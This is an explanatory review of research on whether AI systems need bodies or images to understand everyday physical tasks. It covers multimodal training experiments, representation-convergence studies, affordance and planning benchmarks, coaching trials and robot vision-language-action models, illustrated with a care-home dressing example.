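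The experiment counts against the claim that a body is necessary in practice, at least for ratings. Retraining the model on about 26,000 numbers closed much of the gap, without giving it any physical experience. The numbers came from people with bodies, but that is consistent with the sufficiency view. Nobody has shown that the retrained model would give better advice about dressing someone.

### Different associations and failures at work

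A model's associations can differ from people's without causing it to fail at any task, and human-like lists seem to be a poor guide to which model is more useful. In the listing experiment, Qwen3 8B resembled people more than GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 did, but few managers would choose this small model over either of them to plan a resident's afternoon.

A list that differs from the average isn't necessarily worse, just as the blind participants' judgments about animals weren't necessarily worse. An experienced nurse and a new care assistant might list different things for "stroke", and the nurse's list could be the less typical one.

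Close agreement with people doesn't guarantee good work either. A model may rate "bath" for warmth and touch just as people do, yet fail to tell a trainee to check the water temperature. Conversely, a care assistant might list a closed door under "dignity" while a model lists "respect" and "honor", but this difference does the resident no harm if both tell the trainee to shut the bathroom door before undressing her.

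## Training experiments that add images or video

A training experiment can isolate the effect of adding images or video, unlike a comparison of finished products such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Researchers train two copies of a model on the same text, give one copy images or video as well, and then ask both the same questions in words. If nothing else differs between the copies, any difference in their answers comes from the images or video, but in practice something else usually differs too.

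Experiments that add images or video to training test whether text is enough, a narrower question than whether AI needs a body. If images helped a lot, that would count against relying on text alone, but not against the sufficiency view, which also allows other recorded data.

### Questions people answer by imagining

*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 1,400 multiple-choice questions about things that people know from experience but rarely write down. The questions cover sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell. They ask, for example, which of four fruits has the roughest skin, whether frying a fish is louder than steaming it, and whether your elbows are above or below your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. A separate test of 349 word sets adds sensations inside the body, such as hunger.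 It checks, for example, whether a model's internal representation of "small" is closer to that of "little" than to that of "big".

The study compared 30 models across the two tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the questions, with 69 percent right, compared with 86 percent for a group of seven graduate students and 25 percent for guessing. Developers had built some of the vision-language models by adding vision to a text-only language model, which gave four matched pairs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each pair, without and with vision.

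| Text-only model → version with vision | All questions | Sight | Other senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B → LLaVA 1.6 | 38.3 → 41.6 | 32.6 → 35.3 | 52.4 → 57.6 |
| Mistral 7B → LLaVA 1.6 | 43.0 → 45.6 | 31.4 → 35.9 | 71.9 → 70.0 |
| Qwen2 7B → Qwen2-VL 7B | 49.4 → 51.0 | 39.9 → 41.7 | 73.1 → 74.3 |
| Qwen2 72B → Qwen2-VL 72B | 62.3 → 63.9 | 52.8 → 54.5 | 86.3 → 87.5 |

On average, vision added 2.3 percentage points, but the pairs aren't perfectly matched. Qwen2-VL also received extra training on text conversations, and the smaller Qwen2 model in the table hadn't been tuned to follow instructions. The tuned version scored 47.8 percent, which would make the gain for that pair 3.2 points instead of 1.6, still a small gain. On the word sets, BERT, a text-only model from 2018, scored highest, and a version of BERT with vision did worse.

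On hearing, touch, taste and smell, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92 percent and the students scored 88. The model had never touched or tasted anything, so written records evidently contain most of what these questions require. On sight, it scored 60 percent and the students scored 85. It did worst on questions about shapes, symbols and bodies that turn, fold or change position. For example, no model correctly answered "left" on the first try when asked which way the lower half of a 3 opens if you cut the numeral in half horizontally.

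A model that fails this question may know what a 3 looks like but be bad at working out the result of the cut. The test made such reasoning harder by requiring the answer before the explanation. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones usually reason at length before they answer, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best systems can do now. The comparison within each pair should be more reliable, but it covers only one way of adding vision, which is to attach it to a finished language model.

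Yang and colleagues got a much bigger improvement by training GPT-4o mini on 1,120 of the questions, without any pictures. Its score on the remaining questions rose from 58 to 79 percent. The gain may not come from text alone, because GPT-4o mini had already learned from images and the extra training may have taught it to use that knowledge. The model also seems to have picked up the question writers' habits, since it scored 100 percent on color comparisons, where the students scored only 66. Three small Qwen2 models, trained with a lighter method, hardly changed.

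### When text is scarce

Children hear around a million sentences in their first three years, while language models typically train on tens of billions. Images might matter more to a learner with so little text. *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas, 2023) tested this by training small models on image captions totalling between 64,000 and 32 million words. Some models got only the captions, some also got the pictures, and others got each picture with one word of its caption at a time, so they couldn't learn from which words appear together.

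With very little data, the models trained on pictures paired with single words were the best at judging how related two words are and at predicting features, such as that apples are edible. By 32 million words, the text-only models did as well or better. Pictures with single words were worse than captions alone for learning parts of speech and relations such as opposites. They helped with nouns but not with verbs, probably because a still photograph shows an object, such as a sweater, much better than an action, such as pulling one on.

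Most of the benefit of pictures disappeared when they came with full captions. A model trained on pictures with full captions did little better than one trained on the captions alone, and one type of model did worse with full captions than with single words. Zhuang and colleagues also compared how the models related words to one another, and found almost no difference between the model trained on pictures with full captions and the text-only one. The model with pictures had apparently learned its words from the other words and made little use of the pictures.

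Other small-scale results are mixed. *Language with Vision* (2022) reports that visual information improved word vectors built from two small text collections. In a 2024 experiment, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on video from one child's head camera, and it learned to match many everyday words to pictures. The experiment doesn't measure what training on images adds to a model's answers in words, because the test used pictures and a text-only version of the network couldn't have taken it.

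The BabyLM competition allows a more direct comparison. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, and one track adds images. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) compares an entry in that track with a text-only model. The text-only model generally did as well or better on language tests, except at some late stages of training. The multimodal model's language skills began to decline late in training, and its developers partly restored them by averaging its internal numbers with those of the text-only model.

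Images seem to help with some kinds of word knowledge when a model is trained on very little text, and this benefit fades well before 100 million words. But the evidence for a general rule is thin, because the BabyLM entry was tested on grammar and basic world knowledge instead of word relatedness, and all these models were tiny.

### When text is plentiful

If images only made up for missing text, they would be of no use to a model trained on hundreds of billions of words. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same amount of text plus an equal amount of visual data. Adding raw video made the models very slightly better at predicting web text they hadn't been trained on, and adding captioned images made them slightly worse. The researchers blame the captions, whose wording differs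 from ordinary prose. On a second collection of text, the text-only model predicted best.

Predicting web text is an insensitive test of everyday knowledge, because very little of that text depends on physical details such as how someone's body is positioned. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closer to the ideal experiment in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*. They held the text at 250 billion tokens, added up to 75 billion tokens of image data, and repeated this at six model sizes. The average score on 16 text benchmarks, which included mathematics, coding, trivia and physical common sense, stayed about the same.

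Written puzzles about mazes and maps were an exception to the average. Models that had trained on images did consistently better on these puzzles, even without pictures. The smallest models showed hardly any difference, but the advantage grew with model size. This doesn't fit the idea that images merely substitute for missing text, because these models had plenty of text. It does fit Yang and colleagues' finding that models fell furthest short of people on spatial questions.

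In the maze experiment, the images came with captions and surrounding articles, so the models trained on them also read more text and trained for longer. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to spatial structure learned from the images. That is plausible, but the extra text and training could also explain it. A better comparison would be a model trained on the same captions and articles without the images.

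### What text teaches about seeing

Text seems to help vision more than vision helps text. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes models that all trained on 50 billion tokens of visual data, plus between zero and 200 billion tokens of text. Each increase in text improved the models' understanding of images, but learning to generate images had little effect on their other abilities.

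Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) used more than 100 controlled training runs in *Learning to See Before Seeing* to investigate which kinds of text best prepare a language model to answer questions about images. They trained 16 copies of a model, each on a single kind of writing, such as law, food or computer code. Then they connected each copy to the same vision system, gave it some training with pictures, and asked it questions about images. Code, mathematics and academic writing produced some of the best results on tasks such as counting objects and judging spatial layout. Writing about art and food also did well.

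When the researchers raised the share of text that involves reasoning, performance kept improving until that share reached about three quarters of the total. A small amount of text about how things look also helped, but adding more soon made no difference. The best mixture was about 60 percent reasoning and 15 percent visual description. A model seems able to learn from code how parts fit into a structure and then apply this to a photograph.

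Recognizing what is in the photograph, however, depended more on the vision system and on training with pictures. Removing the picture exercises for recognition did the most damage to this ability. In the care home, a model might work out from text how to get a wheelchair past a bed, but it would need pictures to recognize a wince.

The differences behind these conclusions are modest. In one search over training mixtures, average scores ranged only from 30.7 to 32.7 percent. Han and colleagues also used the same random starting point for every run, so chance may account for some of the rankings. They show, too, that models can answer some questions about images from the wording alone. Even so, their results are good evidence that much of what looks like visual ability comes from training on text.

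### Do text and images lead to the same representations?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed an explanation for why networks can learn so much about seeing from text. According to their *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, as networks grow and learn from more data, they come to represent the world in the same way, whether they learn from text, images or sound. If so, the kind of data a company used wouldn't matter much, and text is the most convenient.

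The evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, a vision model was used to find the ten most similar images, and a language model was used to find the ten captions most similar to that image's caption. The score is the average share of image-caption pairs that appear in both lists. It would be 1 if the lists were always identical and about 0.01 if they were random. More capable language models matched the vision models better.

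*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test and found a score of 0.135, or a little over one match in ten. The score fell to 0.008 when the collection was enlarged to 15 million images. A small collection may contain only a few cars, so both models pick those as the closest matches for another car. In a huge one, the vision model can find cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds captions that name the same make. Two vision models, or two language models, still agreed well in the large collections, scoring between 0.35 and 0.62.

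The score held steady when the researchers let the lists grow with the collection, so that each contained the closest one percent. Text and images therefore lead to similar broad categories but different arrangements within them. Better captions didn't solve this: Koepke and colleagues tried descriptions of up to 500 words, and agreement stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250. The arrangement within a category can matter a lot for the care assistant, because two cardigans with the same description may go over a stiff arm very differently.

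A separate, statistical criticism is that larger models can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected for this by shuffling the pairs to measure the score expected by chance. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbors remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbors out of about a thousand is still a coarse measure.

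The hypothesis also has some support. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share distinctions that match human judgments. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that more capable language models still match vision models better, as long as the captions are accurate and informative, even when cut to a tenth of their length. The match between language and vision models scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But they used 1,024 images at a time, so their result doesn't answer the objection about large collections.

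Researchers disagree partly about what counts as convergence. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the hypothesis claims a very strong form of agreement, while overlapping lists of neighbors are evidence for a weak one. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similarity can't settle what a representation is about, which is close to Barenholtz's warning about maps and probes.

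It is also unclear whether the remaining mismatch will go away. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that it comes from the data and will persist however large models become. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), a small text model trained with a method related to LeCun's matched vision models more closely than did language models 660 times its size that had read over 100 times as much. This suggests that current language models are well short of whatever limit exists, and that text contains more visual structure than a model learns by predicting the next word.

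### Why the gains are small

Images may add little because text already contains most of the information they offer, or because they contain much more that current training fails to extract. A company would stop buying images for this purpose if it believed the first explanation, and look for a better training method if it believed the second.

Text was clearly enough for some knowledge. Models matched the students on questions about rough fruit and noisy frying pans, and Zhuang and colleagues' text-only models caught up once they had more captions. But this doesn't explain well why adding vision barely helped on questions about elbows and half-numerals. Text-only models did poorly on those, so they hadn't learned what they needed from reading.

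Models also seem to neglect visual information when words are available. Captions had this effect in Zhuang and colleagues' study, and Xie and Alanwar saw something similar in a robot's control model. They added a visual tag identifying the task to every camera frame used in training. The model never learned to use the tag, because the language instructions already let it fit the training data.

If poor training methods are to blame, a better method should get more out of the same pictures. *UMM-JEPA* (2026) comes close to testing this. It starts from one small language model and compares ordinary training on images with training that also requires the model to predict abstract summaries of hidden parts of an image. The average score on text tests rose from 59.2 to 61.3. However, the new version also trained on 10 billion extra tokens of images and text, and it improved most in mathematics,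 which a model is unlikely to learn from photographs. The improvement could come from the extra data or from a general benefit of the harder training task.

Researchers could use fairly simple controls to test whether the content of the pictures matters. They could train one model on captions with the right pictures, another on the same captions with the pictures shuffled, and a third on the captions alone. If all three solved mazes equally well, the content of the pictures wouldn't explain their performance. Researchers could also ask each spatial question twice, once with a picture of the scene and once with only a description. A model that succeeds only with the picture can use a layout it is shown but can't work one out from text.

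The most decisive experiment would test information that appears only in pictures. Researchers could invent a garment that fastens behind the left shoulder and add thousands of photographs of people wearing it to the training data, with captions that give only its name. They would then ask the model, in words, how to put the garment on someone with a stiff left arm. Text couldn't have supplied the answer, because nobody has ever described the garment. If the model recognizes the garment in new photographs but can't say where it fastens, it has learned from the pictures but can't use that knowledge in words. If it answers correctly, current training can transfer such knowledge from pictures to language, and small gains from adding images in other experiments would more likely mean that text had already supplied the same information.

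## Tests of everyday physical tasks

Care assistants sometimes slip a plastic bag over a resident's foot so that a tight open-toed stocking slides on easily, then pull the bag out through the toe. The bag was made for something else, but it works because it is thin and slippery. Gibson called such possible uses affordances. People can often tell at a glance whether an odd use would work, even if they have never read about it. If this ability depends on having a body, models should be bad at it.

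### A sweater full of leaves

In *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, Glenberg and Robertson (2000) wrote 18 short stories, each with three versions. In one story, Marissa forgets to take her pillow on a camping trip, so she fills an old sweater with clothes (a familiar solution), leaves (odd but workable) or water (unworkable). Twenty-four students rated each version from 1 (nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible). Across all the stories, the familiar solutions averaged about 6.3, the odd but workable ones 4.6, and the unworkable ones just over 1.

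The researchers compared these ratings with latent semantic analysis, a method that describes each word by the texts it appears in. They had chosen the words so that this method rated leaves and water as about equally unrelated to pillows, and so it couldn't explain why students preferred the leaves. Glenberg and Robertson concluded that people understand such sentences by working out whether a body could do what they describe. They doubted the students were just remembering facts, because the researchers had tried to invent uses that people had rarely or never seen.

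Because the researchers picked words on which the method was bound to fail, the result shows only that this method lacked something the students had. The psychologist Cameron Jones writes in The Conversation that people seem to be drawing on more than language to the extent that text-only models can't predict their responses in such tests, but a later text-only model may predict them.

*Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (Jones, Chang and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier experiment with 123 students and three neural language models. It measured the probability each model assigned to descriptions of workable and unworkable uses of objects, such as someone drying his feet with a shirt or with a pair of glasses. BERT and RoBERTa didn't distinguish between the two kinds of use. GPT-3, by far the largest model, did, and its probabilities accounted for about a third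 of the effect of workability on the students' ratings. Probability is a rough measure of whether a use makes sense, though, because people may seldom write about a use that would work.

Models have since overcome these failures, but they still do poorly on harder tests. In *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs* (2025), which uses images, the best of 17 models, Gemini 2.0 Pro, got 18 percent of answers exactly right, while people scored between 81 and 85 percent. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gave ten newer models 14,000 tasks that require an unusual tool, such as opening a sealed box with a key. The model has to identify the object, the useful part and the property that makes it work, in this case the key, its tip, and the tip's rigidity and sharpness. Models often chose a plausible object, but performance dropped by more than 60 percent when they also had to get the part and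 property right. Software generated both the tasks and the accepted answers, so some workable ideas may have been marked wrong.

### Three ways to get a task wrong

A model can be wrong about how objects behave, where things are, or what the person is trying to achieve. These errors need different fixes, and only some of them are closely related to lacking a body.

In The Decoder's *Why ChatGPT and other language AIs don't know what they're saying*, GPT-4 wrongly answered that a cup with its bottom cut off would hold water better than a lightbulb with its bottom cut off. The cup would be an open tube, but the bulb could be turned upside down and used as a small glass bowl. The model may have answered this way because cups normally hold water. Newer models still make mistakes about simple mechanics. In *PhysicsMind* (2026), GPT-5 had the best overall results on picture questions about balance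 and levers, with a score of 70 percent in each category.

One example of wrong layout is confusing a person's left with the picture's left. When the resident faces the camera, her stiff left arm is on the right side of the photograph, so a trainee following a model that makes this mistake would dress the wrong arm first. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on questions about left and right. All ten scored at least 80 percent on left and right within the picture. On seven questions about a person's own left and right, a small Qwen model got six wrong on all five attempts, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon answered all seven correctly every time. Neither model has a body, so lacking one can't explain the difference.

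Models still trail people on spatial questions more generally. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), people scored 88 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 61 percent. The widest gap, 51 points, was in imagining a scene from another viewpoint. On the 500 spatial questions in *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 72 percent, slightly below the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Astra got 98 percent of the questions about height right but only 27 percent of those about distance. Judging distance is important in tasks such as steering a wheelchair past a bed.

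The best-known example of models missing the point is the question of whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. They should drive, because the car has to be there too, but in early 2026 most models recommended walking because the distance was so short. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, also put the question to 10,000 people, and about 72 percent chose driving. Most models did worse than that, but more than a quarter of the people also got it wrong, despite having embodied experience.

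*The Model Says Walk* (2026) varied the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. Driving is right at any distance because the car has to be there to be washed, so a model that understood the purpose of the trip should always have preferred driving. Instead, the models' preference for walking weakened as the distance grew, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Mentioning the car wash shifted them toward driving by a roughly constant amount, which was too small to make six of the seven models prefer driving at short distances.

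The models had the needed fact but didn't use it. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0 to 85 percent by having it set out the situation and the task before answering. Giving it details such as where the car was parked raised the score only to 30 percent. The improvement depends on the rest of the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same instruction worked in all 100 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but at most 30 percent of the time when it was placed within the long instructions of a commercial product.

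*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 questions with similar traps. One type of question involves carrying water with a slotted spoon and includes numbers that invite a calculation. A model that calculates the number of trips seems not to know that water runs through the slots. But models could usually state the underlying fact when asked about it without the distracting task. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding 55 percent of the traps. The researchers kept questions that had made a model fail, so the score doesn't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

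### Cooking and housework on paper

Household planning tests require a whole sequence of correct steps. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) asked six models for detailed plans for 100 cooking tasks and ran each plan through a program that tracks the state of a kitchen, including which surfaces raw meat has touched. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 17 error-free plans, followed by GPT-5.4 with 13 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 11. One of GPT-5.4's plans called for picking up bread with unwashed hands after handling raw bacon, and did not include turning off the stove.

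Some of the errors depend on the program's rules. The simulated cook can hold only one object at a time, so reaching for an egg while holding a bowl counts as a failure, although people routinely hold a bowl in one hand and pick up an egg with the other. Lu and colleagues nonetheless see such errors as evidence that models treat actions as abstract operations, without a body's limits.

The hygiene errors are more serious. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to predict the effects of each step before committing to it, the number of clean plans rose from 13 to 54. Letting the model act one step at a time and see the results nearly eliminated the errors that block an action, but hidden errors rose from 1.1 to about 2 per plan. The feedback didn't show that a cutting board was contaminated. People can't see bacteria either, and most learn to wash the board because somebody tells them to, so instruction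 seems to matter more than physical experience for this part of kitchen work.

Huang and colleagues gave the ten models 157 planning tasks. In each task, the model chooses actions in a simulated setting and must satisfy every condition of the goal. Some tasks take place in homes and others involve science experiments. The table compares six of the models on these tasks and on the spatial questions.

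| Model | Spatial questions (%) | Planning tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Astra (OpenAI) | 69.4 | 80.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 71.6 | 70.1 |
| Fable (Anthropic) | 62.0 | 63.7 |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 67.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen-Max (Alibaba) | 68.9 | 36.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 51.6 | 31.2 |

Qwen-Max nearly equals Astra on the spatial questions but completes fewer than half as many tasks, so seeing where things are is not enough to complete them. The household tasks include those from ALFWorld, which *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes. A typical ALFWorld task is to find an object, clean, heat or cool it, and put it somewhere. Of 40 tasks from ALFWorld and a related collection, Gemini 4 Argon completed 30 and Astra completed 29. The three models with downloadable weights each completed between 4 and 8.

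Some failures are weak evidence that a model doesn't understand a home. In one task, DeepSeek's model washed a bar of soap and put it in the bathtub, but met only one of three conditions because the simulator treats the tub and its basin as separate places. Gemini 3.8 Flash first did the same and then moved the soap. A person asked to put the soap in the bath would probably have considered the first attempt a success.

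Sitting down is a better example of something that people learn through their bodies. None of the ten models completed any of the eight sitting tasks, in which they controlled a simulated body. Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek's model each reached a couch, issued the command to sit, and stopped after reporting that they were seated, but they failed the simulator's check for sitting. A person can feel the seat supporting their weight. A model might be able to complete the task with a signal from a simulated pressure sensor, which would count as embodiment in the broad sense but wouldn't require a physical body.

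### When a person supplies the hands

In a coaching trial, a person does the physical work and the model gives advice. This tests whether the model knows enough to be useful without having to control anything. *GuideMe* (2026) breaks live coaching into giving an instruction, watching the person carry it out, noticing mistakes and correcting them, but a written answer tests only the first of these.

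The largest trial tested laboratory work, which depends on careful manual work, as skilled trades do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet either alone or with the leading models of the time. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks such as measuring tiny volumes of liquid and growing cells, with unlimited tries. Access to the models did not significantly change how many people completed the core sequence of tasks, which was fewer than one in ten in either group.

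The researchers chose these models for their results on written biology tests, so a lack of textbook knowledge probably wasn't the main problem. The models may have lacked practical know-how, or the novices may have lacked skills that no adviser could give them in words. Collins would expect the second explanation, since he thinks conversation can't teach anyone a practice. A third group, advised by an experienced technician through messages, would have helped to separate these explanations. If that group had done no better than the novices using the models, the problem would be coaching by message.

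Pictures seem to help somewhat. *Generative Tutorial* (2026) compared ready-made visual instructions for physical tasks with AI-generated pictures fitted to the user's situation. People did better work with the generated pictures. They took about as long overall (the estimated difference ranged from 9 percent less time to 8 percent more), but spent less time confirming that they had finished a step. This suggests that instructions work better when they match what is in front of the person, which a camera can capture.

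Studies of cooking and first aid are much smaller, and their designs limit what they can show. In *RegulAR* (2026), 12 people cooked in a campus kitchen while wearing headsets that displayed instructions. The researchers removed some ingredients and supplied misleading ones, such as cocoa powder in place of pepper, which is a good test of whether an AI coach detects what is actually on the counter. But each person cooked two dishes, both with AI coaching from a different system, so the study can't show whether AI coaching is better than a recipe.

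*Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) compared coaching by an AI with paper instructions and with no help. Its 12 participants followed recipes or applied a tourniquet, and each person did the same task all three ways, so practice could have improved their later attempts. The researchers varied the order to balance this out, but with so few people, only a large effect of the coaching would stand out. People who used the assembly coach in *ProcAgent* (2026) rated it highly and didn't find it mentally taxing. Their ratings are evidence that it was pleasant to use, but they don't measure whether people built things better.

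### Tasks that the internet already describes

A task that people often describe online can't test the necessity view very well. The plastic-bag trick, for example, is common advice for people who wear compression stockings, so a model that suggests it may simply be repeating what it read. Old test questions have the same problem. The Decoder's article suggests that GPT-4's better results on affordances could come from earlier test questions as well as from its size or its training on images. The car-wash question spread widely in early 2026, and a later model that answers it correctly may have learned only that answer. *The Model Says Walk* reduces this risk by also using two other scenarios. Across all three, the six failing models answered 9 of 108 prompts correctly.

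Spatial tests have a related weakness. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) points out that a model can answer some questions about a room from general knowledge, without looking closely. For instance, a model could guess the length of a bathtub because most bathtubs are about the same size. On a version of one popular test that removes many of these shortcuts, the researchers' larger model scored 57 percent, down from 63 percent on the original. Shortcuts explain some of its score but probably not most of it.

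Qian and colleagues found that models did significantly worse on rare uses of objects than on common ones. One would expect this if models depend on descriptions, but people also find unusual uses harder. The students in Glenberg and Robertson's study rated workable but odd solutions almost two points lower than familiar ones. To support the view that embodied experience is necessary, models' scores would have to fall much further than people's on the same new items.

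A familiar task, such as cooking, can still contain unfamiliar steps. Lu and colleagues took their cooking tasks from popular how-to websites, so the models had probably read many similar instructions. The models still left out steps that recipes rarely mention, such as washing a dirty eggshell before cracking it. Jones and colleagues warn that text is biased in this way because writers leave out whatever seems too obvious to say.

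*Global PIQA* (2025) comes closest to varying the amount of training text while keeping the physical task the same. More than 350 researchers wrote questions about everyday know-how for over 100 languages, and for one part of the test they translated the same questions into 131 language varieties. Leading models did well overall, but their accuracy on the translated questions differed by up to 68 percentage points between languages. Lack of a body can't explain this gap, because it was the same in every language. The most likely explanation is that the models were trained on much less text in some languages, so they understood questions in those languages less well or couldn't apply what they had learned from other languages.

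## Evidence from robots

Written tests can't show whether a model would understand a task better if it had carried it out. Robots make this easier to study, because engineers can control how much physical experience goes into a model. Most experiments have tested whether knowledge from the web helps a robot act. Far fewer have tested whether acting improves a model's understanding beyond the robot's own tasks, as the view that AI needs embodied experience predicts.

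### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and instructions and outputs robot movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2 made this design well known in 2023. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version from the robotics company Physical Intelligence.

Engineers begin with a vision-language model trained on text and pictures from the web. They then record demonstrations, in which a person typically steers a robot's arms by remote control. Each recording contains the camera images and the robot's joint positions and movements. People label the overall task, such as cleaning a bedroom, and each stage, such as picking up a pillow.

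Language models predict tokens, so the engineers convert the movements into tokens too. The model can then learn to predict the next movement much as it predicts the next word. Joint training mixes these demonstrations with captioned pictures and questions about pictures, so the model can connect the word "pillow" both to web pictures of pillows and to the movements that pick one up.

Producing movements one token at a time is too slow to control a robot in real time. The engineers therefore add a smaller network, the action expert, which turns random numbers into a short sequence of movements through ten rounds of correction. When someone asks the robot to clean a bedroom, the model first generates the next step of the task as text, then the movements for that step. The robot receives new target positions for its arms and grippers 50 times a second.

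Physical Intelligence's training data included about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6 percent of the examples came from other sources, such as other kinds of robots and the web. After training, the robots could still put away dishes and laundry in three homes that were not in the training data.

### What web knowledge gives a robot

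Black and colleagues also trained versions of the model with one source of data left out and tested each on four household tasks, such as making a bed, with ten trials per task. Leaving out the web data made no statistically significant difference on these tasks, while leaving out the data from other robots made performance much worse. But when the robot had to pick up a kind of object that was missing from its demonstrations, the version trained without web data was significantly worse at choosing the right one.

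This experiment understates how much the robot benefits from web data. Even the version without web data started as a vision-language model trained on the web, so the researchers removed only the web data added in later training. *CoT-WAM* (2026) describes a more drastic change that replaced the whole vision-language model with fixed representations of the instruction's text. Success fell by 1 percentage point on a standard set of simulated tasks and by about 10 points on a version that varied the wording and the scenes.

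Two other systems fit the same pattern. In *Qwen-VLA* (2026), adding picture-and-text data to the robot training raised the success rate in a simulated kitchen from 51.1 to 56.0 percent. The robot system in *VLA^2* (2025) can search the web for text and pictures of things it doesn't recognize. Turning off both this search and the system's memory of earlier searches reduced performance most on tasks with Moutai, a brand of Chinese liquor.

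| System | What the researchers removed | Test | Drop in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CoT-WAM* | Vision-language model | Standard tasks | 1.0 |
| *CoT-WAM* | Vision-language model | Varied tasks | 10.0 |
| *Qwen-VLA* | Picture-and-text data in robot training | Simulated kitchen | 4.9 |
| *VLA^2* | Web search and memory | Average of all tasks | 11.0 |
| *VLA^2* | Web search and memory | Moutai and a rack | 48 |
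| *VLA^2* | Web search and memory | Moutai and a cabinet | 52 |

Web knowledge seems mainly to help a robot identify the object an instruction refers to, especially when the object is unfamiliar. A care robot could learn from the web what a compression stocking looks like, but it would still need to learn elsewhere how hard to pull it.

Robots can also get web knowledge through pictures. The instruction "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how a gripper should take hold of the handle. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a later Physical Intelligence model, therefore added an image generator that had learned from web pictures and video. The generator produces a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, and the robot tries to match it. In one test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although its demonstrations only showed food being moved from the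 fridge to the microwave. The generated pictures were critical to its success.

The same robot learned to load a sweet potato into an air fryer without any robot demonstrations of the task. It failed when given a simple request but succeeded when a person talked it through the steps, such as picking up the potato and opening the fryer. The researchers used these instructions to train a planner, which guided the robot about as well as the human coach had. This resembles Harnad's example of learning "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes". Words can teach a new physical task to a system that can already make the component movements, though the robot's training data did include similar appliances in other settings.

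*VLAFlow* (2026) reports that descriptions of movements help a model only if they are accurate. The researchers trained a model to describe movements in words as well as produce them, then shuffled the descriptions so that they no longer matched the movements. The benefit depended on the match, so it didn't come merely from extra practice with language. Most experiments that add images to language models lack such a control.

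Better answers to questions about a scene can also lead to better movements, but the effect may be small. In *Robot-R1* (2025), training a model to reason about robot tasks raised a real robot arm's success rate from 17 to 24 percent when moving a teddy bear, box, cup and sponge.

### Chatbots at the controls

General-purpose models can also control robots without demonstrations. In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to a small two-wheeled robot with a camera. The model received one picture at a time and replied with a command to drive forward, reverse or turn. Its task was to find a toy penguin and touch it.

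The robot touched the penguin in four of five trials. In one trial, the penguin was slightly to the left, and it disappeared from the picture when the robot drove forward 60 centimeters. The model inferred that the penguin was now to the left and turned the robot that way, but later mistook a different toy in the distance for the target. When Spinelli and Martins asked it to knock the penguin over, the model backed the robot away after the first hit to check whether the toy had fallen. The toy was still standing, so the model hit it again. The robot knocked the penguin over in two of five trials.

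Spinelli and Martins think these results challenge the idea that such abilities require a body. They describe GPT-5.1 as trained only on text and images. Even if it also learned from video, it had never controlled this robot. The study used ten trials and one small robot, which is enough to show that the ability exists but not how reliable it is. In the one failed attempt to touch the penguin, the robot got stuck against a table leg and couldn't detect the contact because it had no touch sensors.

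In a more demanding test in August 2025, eight Anthropic employees with little experience of robots tried to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the four who could use Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the four who couldn't completed six. On the tasks that both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. Even with a lifetime of physical experience, the people on Claude's team didn't notice that the other team's table was less than five meters away when they sent their robot forward at a meter per second for five seconds.

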